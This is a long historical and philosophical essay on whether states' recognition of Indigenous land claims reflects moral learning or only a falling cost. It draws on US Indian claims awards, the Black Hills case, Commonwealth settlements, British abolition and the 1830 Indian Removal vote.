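David Hume gave a general account of this situation in section 3 of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He thought the rules of justice, by which he mostly meant rules about property, exist because they are useful to people who live together, have moderately scarce goods and can hurt one another. He then imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak ever to resist or make anyone feel their resentment. The laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, he wrote, but we would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice, and they could have no property against us, because "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

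Hume applied this idea to colonialism in his next paragraph. He wrote that the great superiority of Europeans over Indians had tempted Europeans to imagine that they stood in this relation to them, and so to abandon justice and even humanity. He seems to regard this as a mistake, presumably because Indians were never so helpless. But his theory also implies that if the gap in power had been wide enough, taking their land would have been unkind but not unjust. The political philosopher Brian Barry later objected that such a theory denies the protection of justice to the people who most need it. A defender of Hume can reply that he was explaining how rules of justice arise, and that cruelty to the weak remains wrong on his view. In either case, the distinction between kindness and justice is useful here because people with rights can complain when those rights are violated, whereas a gentle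 master can stop being gentle without breaking any rule.

American law came close to what Hume described. In *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require the government to pay for taking land that Indians have always occupied but that Congress has never formally recognized as theirs. According to the Indian Claims Commission's *Final Report* (1978), the ruling meant that the tribe held its land merely by the grace of the sovereign.

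Friedrich Nietzsche argued in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887, second essay, section 10) that as a community becomes more powerful, it punishes offenders less harshly because they are less of a danger to it. He compared this to the way a creditor becomes more humane as he becomes richer. He imagined a society so sure of its strength that it could let those who harmed it go unpunished. He called this mercy and said it was the privilege of the most powerful.

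Nietzsche's idea of a strong party forgiving a debt owed to it is a good description of how the British came to view the Highlanders once the clans were disarmed. It fits compensation for land less well, because a settler state that took land by fraud or force is the debtor. Such a state is strong enough either to pay or to refuse, so we can't predict from its strength alone which it will do.

### Apologies

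Formal apologies came late. In December 2009, 119 years after Wounded Knee, President Obama signed a defence spending bill in which the United States apologized to Native peoples for "violence, maltreatment, and neglect". Congress added that nothing in the apology authorized or supported any claim against the government. Obama signed the bill without a public ceremony.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the easiest grades of generosity come first. By 2009 American tribes had already had 75 years of federally supported self-government under the Indian Reorganization Act, with a serious interruption for termination, and Congress had opened a tribunal for their land claims in 1946. One possible reason is that apologizing is harder than it looks. An apology admits fault, which may help someone in court, and it requires the dominant group to give up a story it likes to tell about itself.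 John Howard, Australia's prime minister from 1996 to 2007, refused for a decade to apologize for the removal of Aboriginal children from their families, partly because of the risk of legal liability. Kevin Rudd apologized in February 2008, soon after taking office, but his government ruled out a national compensation fund.

In Canada, the money came before the apology. The government and the churches had separated Indigenous children from their families and languages in residential schools. Former pupils sued in large numbers, and a settlement worth several billion dollars took effect in 2007. Prime Minister Stephen Harper apologized in June 2008, but by then the apology added little to what the government already owed. New Zealand includes its apologies in the statutes that settle each tribe's claims, so they come with money and land. Elizabeth II signed the first large settlement statute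 in person in 1995.

### The Indian Claims Commission

In 1863 the US Congress barred tribes from the Court of Claims, and from 1881 it let them in only by passing a special act for each case. According to the historical survey in the Indian Claims Commission's report, Congress began allowing these cases as the last armed resistance faded. By 1946 tribes had filed almost 200 claims and won awards on 29. That year Congress created the commission to hear and resolve all the old claims, and it spent 32 years working out what the United States owed for Indian land.

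Supporters of the 1946 act gave different reasons for it. The House committee wanted to right "a continuing wrong" and to reward Indians for their patriotism. The secretary of the interior said the law would improve America's moral standing with minority peoples abroad. Representative Henry Jackson, who chaired the committee, complained that Congress was "being harassed constantly" by claims bills and wanted to be rid of them. Morality, reputation and convenience were all reasons to pass the act, so the vote is weak evidence for any one explanation over the others.

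A tribe that claimed land first had to prove that it alone had used a definite area for a long time. Many tribes had shared land without thinking of it as exclusively theirs, but if several had hunted in an area, usually none of them recovered anything for it. The commission then worked out what the land had been worth on the date of the treaty and subtracted what the tribe had received. Finally, it subtracted offsets, the value of certain things the government had voluntarily given the tribe over the years. Lawyers could take up to 10 per cent of what was left. The commission could not return any land, and its decision barred the tribe from ever raising the matter again.

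It also refused to pay interest in most cases. In one earlier lawsuit, a $3 million award had earned $15 million in interest, and the government's lawyers warned the Supreme Court that interest on all the claims could run into billions. The Court allowed interest only where the government had taken property in the strict constitutional sense, which covered few of the claims.

By September 1978 the Indian Claims Commission had awarded $818,172,606.64, some of it still subject to appeal. It had made awards in 342 of its 617 cases and dismissed 204, and most of the others went to the Court of Claims. The total is close to the $800 million that the government said it had paid for the land. It comes to about 41 cents for each of the nearly two billion acres that tribes had ceded, or about $990 for each Indian counted in 1970. In 1978 the federal government spent $818 million every sixteen hours.

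The rule on interest greatly reduced the bill. If each award had earned 5 per cent simple interest for a hundred years, the total would have been about $4.9 billion. Compound interest at the same rate would have brought it to more than $100 billion, or between 4 and 5 per cent of American GDP in 1978. These figures are rough because the treaties had many different dates, but they show that a country can acknowledge a debt in full and still calculate it in a way that makes it easy to pay.

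Later American payments were larger, but most settled lawsuits over the government's poor management of tribes' money. The government has held this money in trust since the early nineteenth century, first treaty payments and then income from tribes' land (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Indian Gaming's *Interior Department Statement on Pembina Judgment Fund Settlement* puts settlements with more than 100 tribes at over $3.7 billion. The Pembina case concerned money that the government had awarded as compensation for land and then, according to the lawsuit, mishandled.

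### The Black Hills award

The seizure of the Black Hills in 1877 was one of the few cases that qualified for interest. The treaty of 1868 had set the land apart for the "absolute and undisturbed use" of the Sioux, as quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980). The Court agreed that Congress had taken the land and owed just compensation. It upheld the U.S. Court of Claims' judgment in *Sioux Nation of Indians* (1979), which valued the land at $17,103,484 and added simple interest of 5 per cent a year from February 1877. Over 103 years, the interest came to about $88 million, more than four fifths of an award of roughly $105 million. Compound interest at the same rate would have brought the total to about $2.6 billion.

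The Homestake mine in the Black Hills produced around 40 million ounces of gold before it closed in 2002. Even at $20.67 an ounce, the official price until 1933, that gold would be worth more than $800 million, about as much as the claims commission awarded to all the tribes in the country combined. The land was worth less than this in 1877 because mining the gold took a great deal of labour and capital, but a price fixed at that date gave the Sioux no share of the gold mined later.

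The Sioux tribes refused the money, which has stayed in a government account. Nobody outside the government and the tribes seems to know the balance. Plains Humanities' *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* gives more than $600 million for the late 1990s, PBS's *Why the Sioux Are Refusing $1.3 Billion* (2011) gives the figure in its title, and South Dakota's public broadcaster, SDPB (2022), gives $2 billion. Nauman's *Black Hills holy lands still not for sale* (2025) reports only speculation that the balance exceeds $1 billion. According to SDPB, the lawyer Mario Gonzalez said in an oral history series by Little Wound School, on the Pine Ridge Reservation, that accepting payment could forfeit all claims to the land. When a journalist asked the government for the balance, the Oglala president, Frank Star Comes Out, called the request an underhanded way of getting the tribe to accept the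 award implicitly, ICT's *Black Hills still not for sale* reported.

Some tribal members have gone to court to have the money distributed, which is understandable given that PBS put unemployment on the Pine Ridge Reservation above 80 per cent. But these very poor communities have turned down this much money for over forty years, which is good evidence that many Sioux do not accept money as a substitute for land. In the 1980s Senator Bill Bradley of New Jersey proposed returning about 1.3 million acres of federal land in the area and leaving private owners alone. South Dakota's members of Congress opposed the bill and it failed. The government could easily afford $105 million, but returning the land would have met resistance from people who lived next to it and used it.

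### Small bills and a large one

In 1994, before it knew how much it owed, the New Zealand government proposed to settle all historical Māori claims for a total of NZ$1 billion. Māori rejected the cap at meetings across the country and the government later dropped it, but the early settlements stayed on the scale it had set. Ngāi Tahu, whose ancestors had sold most of the South Island for very little and never received many of the reserves they were promised, settled in 1998 for NZ$170 million plus some land and other rights. Estimates of the tribe's losses depend heavily on assumptions about what the land would have earned, but they start at about NZ$12 billion, which would make the payment less than 2 per cent of the loss. Ngāi Tahu and Waikato-Tainui, which had settled for the same sum in 1995, also have a clause entitling them to more if the total for all tribes passes NZ$1 billion in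 1994 money. The total has passed that amount, and both tribes have received further payments.

Canada's bill is much larger. In 2023 a federal court approved C$23.3 billion for First Nations children and families harmed by underfunded child welfare services and the government's failure to provide other essential services. The same year, Canada and Ontario agreed to pay C$10 billion to the Anishinaabe nations that signed the Robinson Huron Treaty of 1850. The treaty had promised annual payments that would rise with the income from the land. Governments raised them to four dollars a person in 1875 and left them there while mining and timber companies made fortunes.

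| Payment or liability | Amount | Share of one year's national output |
|---|---|---|
| Indian Claims Commission, all awards to 1978 | US$818 million | 0.03 per cent (1978) |
| Black Hills award, 1980 | about US$105 million | 0.004 per cent (1980) |
| New Zealand treaty settlements, total to 2023 | about NZ$2.6 billion | 0.7 per cent (2023) |
| Canada, child welfare compensation | C$23.3 billion | 0.8 per cent (2023) |
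| Canada, recorded contingent liabilities, March 2023 | about C$76 billion | 2.6 per cent (2023) |

The last figure is the Canadian government's estimate of what it will probably have to pay on unresolved claims, most of them Indigenous. It equals about a sixth of a year's federal revenue. In 2015 the estimate was roughly C$11 billion. The table compares totals built up over decades with a single year's output, so it makes the older programmes look more expensive than they were at the time.

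Canada's settlements are hard to explain by low cost alone, because the bill was so large. Moral learning is one possible reason, since Canadian governments after 2015 chose to negotiate many claims that earlier ones had fought. But the courts and the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal had also been ruling against the government. The tribunal ruled in 2016 that Canada was discriminating against First Nations children, and in 2019 it ordered compensation of C$40,000 for each eligible child. The government challenged that order, lost, and then settled. Many of the largest Canadian claims also concern living people whom the state harmed recently, which makes them harder to dismiss than claims about treaties signed generations ago.

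### Land and the power to make laws

Governments that returned land mostly chose land that few voters were using. The Aboriginal Land Rights Act of 1976 has put about half of Australia's Northern Territory under Aboriginal ownership, but Aboriginal people could claim only land that nobody else owned or leased, and pastoral leases they already held. Much of the returned land is desert. In Canada's eastern Arctic, a 1993 agreement gave Inuit title to about 350,000 square kilometres, with mineral rights over roughly a tenth of it. In return, Inuit gave up their other land claims there.

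Alaska is an exception because the government needed a settlement there. Oil companies had found a huge field at Prudhoe Bay in 1968 and wanted to build a pipeline across land that Alaska Natives had never ceded. In 1971 Congress settled the dispute with 44 million acres and $962.5 million, more money than the claims commission ever awarded to all the other tribes combined. Alaska Natives were a small minority with no army, but they could hold up the pipeline, which gave them a bargaining position like the one strong tribes had held in the eighteenth century. Later disputes over land title and fishing followed a similar pattern.

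Tribes in the rest of the United States have recovered land slowly. Tribal trust land now covers about 56 million acres, according to the Congressional Research Service, compared with the 48 million acres Indians still held in 1934, although the two figures may not count exactly the same kinds of land. In ninety years of official support, tribes have regained less than a tenth of what they lost between 1887 and 1934.

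Law-making authority is the hardest of these to put a date on because American tribes never entirely lost it. Their power to govern themselves is older than the United States, and the treaties acknowledged it, so some Indigenous thinkers object to the idea that a state can give it. Tribes run their own courts, police and taxes, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Oliphant v. Suquamish Indian Tribe* (1978) that they can't prosecute non-Indians for crimes on their reservations. Congress has since restored that power for only a few offences, and it can still override tribal law, as it did during termination.

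Newer arrangements transfer authority within narrow limits. Nunavut, the Canadian territory created in 1999, has an Inuit-led government in practice because most of its residents are Inuit, but all residents can vote, and the federal parliament could in principle change the territory's powers. Under a treaty in force since 2000, the laws of the Nisga'a of British Columbia prevail over federal and provincial laws on some subjects, such as language and culture. The treaty covers about 2,000 square kilometres, less than a tenth of the area the Nisga'a had claimed. In New Zealand, a 2014 law made the Te Urewera national park a legal person, governed by a board on which the Tūhoe people now hold most of the seats. Australia has no equivalent at the national level, and in 2023 its voters rejected a constitutional amendment to create a purely advisory Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander body.

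## Moral learning and low cost: how to tell them apart

A government that returns desert land gives up so little that it would do so whether it cared a great deal about the recipients or hardly at all. To tell how much it cares, we have to predict what a concerned government and an indifferent one would each do when more is at stake.

### A rule for when recognition comes

Suppose that a dominant group grants recognition whenever

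w·b + p ≥ c

Here b is what the weaker group gains from recognition, and w is the weight the dominant group gives that gain for moral reasons. If w is 0, the dominant group doesn't care about the weaker group's gain, and if w is 1, it cares about that gain as much as its own. Pressure, p, is the loss the dominant group expects if it refuses recognition, for example through war, boycotts or lawsuits. The cost, c, is the land, money or authority it gives up if it agrees.

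On the low-cost explanation, w was always small and c fell. On the moral learning explanation, w rose, and it stays high even if c rises again. The table applies the rule to a society with little concern (w = 0.1) and one with a lot (w = 0.7), with b = 10 in both. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities.

| Weaker group | p | c | w·b + p if w = 0.1 | w·b + p if w = 0.7 |
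|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, with land | 8 | 6 | 9: recognition | 15: recognition |
| Weak, with land | 0 | 6 | 1: refusal | 7: recognition |
| Weak, with little land | 0 | 0.5 | 1: recognition | 7: recognition |
| Weak, with little land, after the cost rises | 0 | 3 | 1: withdrawal | 7: recognition continues |

The society with little concern makes treaties with a strong group because refusing would mean losing 8, while agreeing means giving up only 6. When the group can no longer fight, pressure falls to 0, and a concern worth 1 is too small to protect land worth 6. Once most of the land is gone, the society grants recognition because that means giving up only 0.5. Events in the United States followed roughly this order. An observer would see the society become harsher and then kinder, although its concern never changed.

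Only the society with a lot of concern would have recognized the weak group while it still had its land. Both societies make treaties with strong groups and recognize weak groups that have little left, so we couldn't use those cases to tell them apart. If the cost later rises from 0.5 to 3, perhaps because someone finds oil on a reservation, the society with little concern withdraws recognition and the other does not.

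Under the rule, a dominant group grants recognition if w is at least (c − p)/b and refuses if w is lower, so a single decision shows only whether w reaches that threshold. In this example, recognizing a weak group that still has its land requires a w of at least 0.6, while recognizing one with little land requires only 0.05. We can't infer anything about w from a treaty with a strong group.

Even a costly act doesn't show moral learning, because w may always have been high. Evidence of learning must also include an earlier refusal when the cost was similar or lower.

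The rule also assumes that the dominant group knows what recognition is worth to the weaker group. The reformers who supported allotment in effect put the benefit of common land, b, at zero or below, so even a very high w would not protect the land. A refusal can therefore come from bad judgment as well as from lack of concern. One check is whether the reformers changed their minds when the people they meant to help objected.

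A society also doesn't have a single w, because its members care to different degrees and have different amounts to lose. This complicates the rule but also provides a way to test it. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize* (2019) uses such differences to study another reform, Britain's extension of the vote in 1832. It tests public opinion, political advantage and fear of revolution against one another as explanations for how individual members of the House of Commons voted in March 1831. Mass support and peaceful agitation played an important part. Political advantage also moved some members, especially those from counties that would gain seats, and violent unrest had some influence in towns but not in the countryside. Because the members all voted on the same day, comparing their votes can separate motives that would be indistinguishable in a list of dates.

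### Concern for the environment and the price of acting on it

Social scientists have tested a similar idea on individuals. In *Green and Greenback*, Diekmann and Preisendörfer (2003) tested the low-cost hypothesis, that concern for the environment affects behaviour mainly when acting on it takes little money and effort. For example, someone who worries about pollution may sort bottles for recycling and still drive to work. They found support for the hypothesis in a random sample of 2,307 people in Germany. In *Experimental evidence of an environmental attitude-behavior gap in high-cost situations*, Farjam, Nikolaychuk and Bravo (2019) ran an online experiment with real money and real consequences, and also found that attitudes influenced choices when the cost was low but not when it was high. There are exceptions, such as some concerned consumers who choose green electricity even when ordinary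 electricity is much cheaper.

The low-cost explanation of recognition doesn't require the low-cost hypothesis, which is a stronger claim. In the rule above, attitudes and costs add up, so a higher w can always make up for a higher c. *The impact of attitudes and behavioral costs on environmental behavior*, a study of household recycling, distinguishes theories of this kind from the low-cost hypothesis, in which the effect of attitudes depends on the cost. If the hypothesis also holds for how people treat each other, w itself shrinks when a lot is at stake, and people's kindness when little is at stake would be a poor guide to what they would do in those situations.

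Findings about German households may not apply to governments, because politics may make demanding action easier. A person who gives up driving bears the whole burden and barely affects the climate, whereas a law can spread the burden across everyone and achieve much more. One vote almost never decides an election, so people can vote for an expensive moral policy knowing their vote will hardly change what they pay. A costly national policy may therefore rest on fairly mild concern among many voters.

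### The argument that only the cost changed

The argument for the low-cost explanation goes roughly like this:

1. Europeans knew the moral case against dispossession from the sixteenth century.
2. They kept taking land for as long as they wanted it and could get it.
3. Most recognition came after most of the land had gone, and it went furthest where it required the least.
4. Governments sometimes cut recognition back when it became less convenient.
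5. So the best explanation is that their concern stayed small while the cost fell.

The dates and payments already described support the second and third premises, and termination is an example of the fourth. But the first premise is the strongest. Some of the dominant groups' own most respected thinkers made the objection near the start, so the groups did not act badly for lack of anyone who had thought of it, and their later kindness does not look like a discovery.

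Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican friar who held the leading chair of theology at Salamanca, gave a lecture on the American Indians in 1539, a few years after Spaniards had seized the Inca emperor. He argued that the Indians had been the true owners of their lands before the Spaniards came, and that neither unbelief nor sin took away their ownership. He also argued that Emperor Charles V was not lord of the whole world, and that the pope had no authority to give him America. In his view, discovery gave Spain no better claim to the Indians' lands than the Indians would have had to Spain if they had sailed there first. Later that year Charles ordered the Dominicans at Salamanca to stop discussing the subject and hand over their papers.

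Vitoria accepted some grounds for conquest. He thought Spaniards had a right to travel, trade and preach in America, and that they could fight if the Indians prevented them. He thought they could also fight to save innocent people from human sacrifice. Defenders of the empire could justify a lot with these grounds, so the moral case against conquest that Europeans knew in 1539 was weaker than the one most people would make today.

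Bartolomé de las Casas had fewer reservations and much more influence. He went to the Caribbean in 1502 and later became a priest, and for years he lived off the forced labour of Indians the colonial government had assigned to him. In 1511 the Dominican Antonio de Montesinos told the settlers of Hispaniola in a sermon that they were in mortal sin. Las Casas did not give up his Indians until 1514. He then campaigned on behalf of the Indians for half a century, and his *Short Account of the Destruction of the Indies* (1552) made Spanish cruelty notorious across Europe.

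His lobbying helped produce the New Laws of 1542, in which Charles V banned the enslavement of Indians and ordered that grants of Indian labour should end when their holders died. Settlers in Peru rebelled, and in 1546 they killed the viceroy whom Charles had sent to enforce the laws. By then Charles had revoked the rule on inheritance. This looks like the last row of the table for a society with little concern, although Charles also had a selfish reason for the original laws, since he did not want his colonists to become a hereditary nobility. The ban on slavery survived on paper, with exceptions.

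The first premise is true, but an argument can be known long before a society accepts it. Vitoria lectured in Latin to theology students, and few of the people who took land in Virginia or New South Wales can have known what he said. The argument could spread for centuries, and w could rise as it did, without anyone adding a new idea. Acceptance can be slow even in one person. Las Casas once proposed bringing African slaves to the Caribbean to spare the Indians, and only much later wrote that enslaving Africans was just as unjust.

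This reply shows that early knowledge doesn't prove concern stayed the same, but it doesn't show that concern changed. Saying that each society acted when it had finally learned explains nothing if the action is the only proof of the learning. Defenders of moral learning need evidence of concern that doesn't depend on recognition that required little sacrifice.

### Whether safety lets concern grow

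The argument also assumes that the end of a threat changes p and c but not w. The philosophers Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), give a reason to doubt this. They compare human morality to the armour of the water flea. In some species, a flea grows spines and a helmet only if it detects chemical traces of predators as it develops, because armour takes energy and slows it down. They think people likewise come to restrict their moral concern to their own group when they grow up among signs that outsiders are dangerous. These signs include violence, infectious disease, competition for scarce resources and what others say about outsiders. Where the signs are weak or absent, concern can extend further.

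They call this wider concern inclusivist morality, and they describe it as a "luxury good" because it is likely to be common and stable only where people are fairly safe and prosperous. If they are right, the defeat of a rival immediately reduces what the dominant group has to fear and, over time, makes a higher w possible. Low threat would then be one of the causes of moral learning and not an alternative to it.

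Buchanan and Powell think that wider moral concern takes more than safety. In their view, peaceful dealings between groups have usually rested on strategic self-interest, and people still favour their own group even when they feel no hostility to others. Wider concern also needs things like trade with strangers, literacy and practice in seeing things from other people's point of view. Americans of the 1890s were safe from Indian attack and had most of these advantages, yet allotment continued for another forty years.

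On this theory, if signs of danger mainly affect people as they grow up, concern should take about a generation to change. Londoners' attitude to the Highlanders changed too quickly for that, at least in Macaulay's account, and the change was probably just relief. The decades between the end of fighting and recognition in the settler states fit better. Buchanan and Powell allow for longer delays, since habits can outlast the conditions that produced them, but a theory that allows for a delay of any length is hard to test by dates.

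Much of their evidence compares societies. Ethnocentric attitudes are more common where infectious disease is more common. In experiments where one person proposes how to split a sum of money and a stranger can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing, people from societies with developed markets tend to propose fairer splits. Hostility to minorities and foreigners often rises in economic slumps, and attitudes to slavery and animals began to change widely around the time productivity began to rise quickly in western Europe.

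The low-cost explanation predicts most of this too. Prosperous people give up less that matters to them when they share, and Buchanan and Powell themselves say that higher productivity reduced the cost of sharing with strangers. Someone who is generous in good years and hostile in bad ones may have had the same w all along. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that the book is mostly limited to explaining how concern comes to include more people. That leaves out mistakes like allotment, whose supporters already cared about Indians.

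Buchanan and Powell also expect wider concern to shrink if danger returns, or if enough people wrongly believe it has, and they note that some leaders have an interest in spreading that belief. Suppose a war scare reduces w from 0.7 to 0.2 just as the cost rises to 3. The society's concern is now worth only 2, so it withdraws recognition even though it had learned something. A better test of moral learning is a rise in cost without a rise in fear, as when land becomes valuable or a court case makes a promise expensive to keep. If recognition ends then, the low-cost explanation is the more likely one.

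### What Britain gave up to end the slave trade

A society that makes a large sacrifice for people who can't reward or punish it gives much better evidence of concern. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape looked for the most expensive example in modern history and chose Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade from 1807 to 1867. They define costly moral action as having an explicit moral justification and leaving the acting state's citizens materially worse off on balance. Most citizens should realize that it has costs, and its strongest supporters must bear some of them.

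Britain had a lot to lose from abolition. Its ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807 and passed a law to free the slaves in British colonies in 1833. Other countries went on buying slaves, so British planters had to compete with cheaper producers, and by 1850 Britain's share of world sugar production had fallen to 15 per cent. Meanwhile the navy patrolled the African coast for slave ships, and diplomats bribed or threatened other governments into giving up the trade.

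Kaufmann and Pape put the cost at 1.78 per cent of national income a year for sixty years, and the number of British deaths at about 5,000, most of them from disease. By comparison, between 1975 and 1996 rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of national income in development aid that didn't require the recipient to buy from the donor.

In Kaufmann and Pape's estimate, the naval, legal and diplomatic effort came to only 0.05 per cent of national income a year, and compensation to slave owners to 0.09 per cent. Most of the rest is business that Britain gave up or lost, chiefly the slave trade itself and exports to the West Indies, so the estimate depends on how that business would otherwise have developed. The items in their table add up to 1.95 per cent, not the estimated 1.78 per cent, perhaps because some overlap. The number of deaths depends on whom one counts. Lester gives 1,587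 casualties for the West Africa Squadron, while Kaufmann and Pape include army garrisons, inland expeditions and civilian officials. But even if the true economic cost was half their estimate, it was several times what most rich countries now give in aid.

The British public knew it was paying to end slavery. In 1833 Parliament voted £20 million in compensation to slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), this was about 5 per cent of a year's GDP, and the government expected to need a 4 per cent tax rise for ten years to cover it. Taxes that protected sugar grown by free workers in British colonies from slave-grown competition cost consumers at least another £5 million a year between 1835 and 1846. Marginal Revolution also summarizes a recent paper by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan,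 which finds that ideology was the main factor explaining which politicians voted to continue the navy's patrols against the slave trade. At their peak around 1850, the patrols used more than 14 per cent of the fleet.

Britain also meets the other half of the test, because it had earlier failed to act. Kaufmann and Pape report that most Britons had long thought slavery immoral by the mid-eighteenth century, but that there was no significant support for acting against it before the early 1780s. In 1791 and 1792, about 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade. The moral argument was already familiar, but people had become willing to do more about it. None of the other cases considered here is a clearer example of moral learning.

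The motives behind it were mixed, however. Most of the campaign's support came from Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, whom the law barred from universities and many public offices. Kaufmann and Pape argue that Dissenters saw slavery as part of the same corrupt system that oppressed them at home, and that many expected God to punish England for it. The Dissenters knew little about African cultures and wanted to turn freed slaves into pious, obedient workers. If people gave up money partly to save their own country from divine anger, the size of the sacrifice overstates the weight they gave to Africans' interests.

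Pressure also played a part. Leon Ablan (2024) argues that slaves in the Caribbean helped bring about their own emancipation, and a large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 came shortly before the law that freed them. Blackburn's *Gunboat Abolitionism* stresses strategic reasons for the decision of 1807. The victory at Trafalgar had removed the threat of invasion, and Parliament did not want the United States to get the moral credit for acting first. The victory also fits Buchanan and Powell's argument, since fear of revolution had helped to block abolition through most of the war with France. Neither revolt nor strategy explains much about the patrols of the 1840s, because Africans on their way to Brazil could not harm Britain.

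The Dissenters were never a majority, but after 1832 they made up about 21 per cent of the electorate, and the two main parties were so evenly matched that neither could do without their votes. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll", in which politicians who care mainly about power adopt the cause of a committed minority to win or keep office. A country can therefore behave as if it had a high w even if only a fifth of its voters have one, as long as those voters are organized and the parties need them.

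Britain gave way on one major point in 1846, when Parliament voted to equalize the taxes on free-grown and slave-grown sugar. This made sugar cheaper in Britain and increased the demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba. By the late 1840s traders were shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa. Yet in 1850 the Commons refused to withdraw the naval squadron. By Kaufmann and Pape's figures, higher sugar prices had cost Britain much more than the patrols, so it dropped the more expensive commitment and kept the cheaper one. Support for free trade had a lot to do with the sugar vote, but the low-cost explanation would have predicted the same choice.

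The campaign still shows that dominant groups sometimes help the weak even when it is expensive. It is weaker evidence about settler states, partly because Kaufmann and Pape chose it as the extreme case and know of no other that clearly meets their definition. They also think it succeeded partly because it didn't change the balance of wealth and power inside Britain. The planters who lost most had few votes in Parliament, whereas many voters in Australia and the American West lived on the land in question.

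## Whether people far from the contest were kinder than those near it

Voters who lived on taken land had a reason not to give it back. People elsewhere in the country had heard the same sermons and lived under the same constitution, but would have lost nothing. If recognition depends mainly on what people stand to lose, support should have been weakest near the contested land and stronger further away. If it depends mainly on moral ideas shared across the country, distance should have made little difference.

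If people are more generous when they have less to lose, those far from a frontier should have been kinder than those near it, but such a gap could also have other causes. People near a frontier often had more to fear as well as more to lose, and fear may itself narrow moral concern, as Buchanan and Powell argue. Regions also differ in religion and political party.

### The vote on Indian removal

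In 1830 the Cherokee, Creek, Choctaw, Chickasaw and Seminole still held large areas of the American South, and planters wanted the land for cotton. The federal government had promised Georgia in 1802 that it would buy out the Indians there once it could do so peaceably, but after 1819 the Cherokee refused to sell any more land. Georgia then declared that its laws would apply on Cherokee land from June 1830. President Andrew Jackson asked Congress for money and authority to exchange the tribes' land for land west of the Mississippi. He described the move as voluntary, but told the tribes they would have to submit to state law if they stayed.

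The best-known opponent of removal was Jeremiah Evarts, a lawyer who worked for a large missionary society in Boston and wrote under the name William Penn. *Cherokee Removal, A Voice of Protest* (1982), which reprints some of his work, calls him the most influential voice against removal. Evarts argued that the United States had guaranteed the tribes' land in treaties and would break its word by removing them. In February 1830 the Cherokee Phoenix, the Cherokee Nation's newspaper, reprinted his closing essay, which attacked the plan for Congress to collect many tribes on a tract perhaps 150 miles long and 100 miles wide, where white officials would govern them.

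More than a hundred newspapers carried the essays, and opponents of removal, including many women, organized petitions to Congress. *Congress and the Political Economy of the Indian Removal Act* (Jenkins and Gray, 2023) maps the petitions by House district. Most came from free states. The only ones from slave states were single petitions from districts in Delaware, Maryland and Virginia, far from the land in question.

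The Senate passed the Indian Removal Bill by 28 to 19, but it nearly failed in the House. Joseph Hemphill, a Pennsylvania member of President Jackson's party, proposed sending three commissioners from states with no claim to the land to ask the tribes whether they wanted to move. The Speaker broke three ties on procedural votes, the first of which kept Hemphill's plan from replacing the bill. The House passed the bill by 102 to 97 on 26 May 1830.

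Jenkins and Gray's estimates imply that about three quarters of the voting members from slave states supported the bill to remove the southern tribes, and about two thirds of those from free states opposed it. We would expect this gap if people are more generous when they have less to lose. But the estimates also imply that roughly 35 members from free states voted for removal, though their constituents would get almost none of the land. The bill would have failed if three of them had switched sides.

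### Land, slavery, party and religion

Carlson and Roberts (2006), in *Indian lands, "Squatterism," and slavery*, tested whether economic interests explain the House vote on removal. They related members' votes to their support for Jackson, to slaveholding interests and to a vote in the same week on a bill that made it easier for squatters to buy the federal land they had settled without permission. According to the summary in Carlson's university profile, *Leonard A. Carlson*, the most likely supporters of removal were Jackson's followers who had voted for the squatters' bill, and slaveholders who wanted more influence for the slave states in Congress.

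These results support an explanation based on interests, but not one based on distance alone. A Virginia slaveholder would probably never farm Cherokee land, but he could gain allies in Congress if other slaveholders did. The squatter vote is an imperfect measure of interest, though. A member could have voted for both bills because he expected his constituents to get land, because he believed in cheap land for poor farmers, or because his party leaders told him to.

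Jenkins and Gray compared how well several factors predicted members' votes on the bill. Guessing that every member voted for it would be right about half the time. Knowing only whether a member's state allowed slavery predicts 72 per cent of the votes correctly, while knowing only his party predicts 86 per cent. Their most direct measure of closeness, whether a district contained tribes due for removal or lay on the route west, predicted only 58 per cent and had no clear effect once they took party and the other factors into account. However, this measure combined districts that would gain land with districts that people would merely pass through, so it is a poor measure of who stood to profit.

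The best predictor was a score for each member's general political position, which was 94 per cent accurate. Jenkins and Gray conclude that ideology mattered most. But they took the scores from members' votes in the same Congress, which voted on removal many times. A planter's interests would also have influenced his votes on other bills. The scores therefore can't show that members acted on principle rather than interest.

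Party loyalty better explains the northern votes that carried the bill. When some of Jackson's supporters wavered because their constituents objected, party leaders made the vote a test of loyalty. By the arithmetic above, about a fifth of the Jacksonians who voted still opposed the bill, while almost none of the other members supported it. David Crockett of Tennessee, who had fought under Jackson against the Creeks, was one of those who opposed the bill. The Cherokee Phoenix printed a report of the debate in which he announced he would vote against it. He narrowly lost his seat the next year.

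Opponents of removal also had their own interests in protecting the Cherokee. Some disliked Jackson, and others did not want slavery to spread. Their own states had mostly finished taking Indian land. Many southerners called northern opposition hypocritical for that reason, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Indian Removal Act*. *Speeches on the Passage of the Bill*, a collection that opponents published in Boston in 1830, lists the southern claim that Georgia was only following ten other states, but the editor flatly denied it. The Senate vote slightly supports the southerners' view. Only four of Jackson's opponents in the Senate supported removal, and two of them represented Indiana, a free state where the Miami and Potawatomi still held a great deal of land.

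Religion is harder to separate from distance. Evarts's society ran schools among the Cherokee, and northern churchgoers read letters from the missionaries and gave money to support them. These churchgoers may have objected because they knew more about the Cherokee rather than because they had less to lose. White southerners were also devout, but hardly any of their districts petitioned. This doesn't rule religion out, because many of them belonged to different denominations, and Jenkins and Gray did not measure religion. The most likely explanation is that religion gave people a reason to object and living far from the land made it easier to act on that reason.

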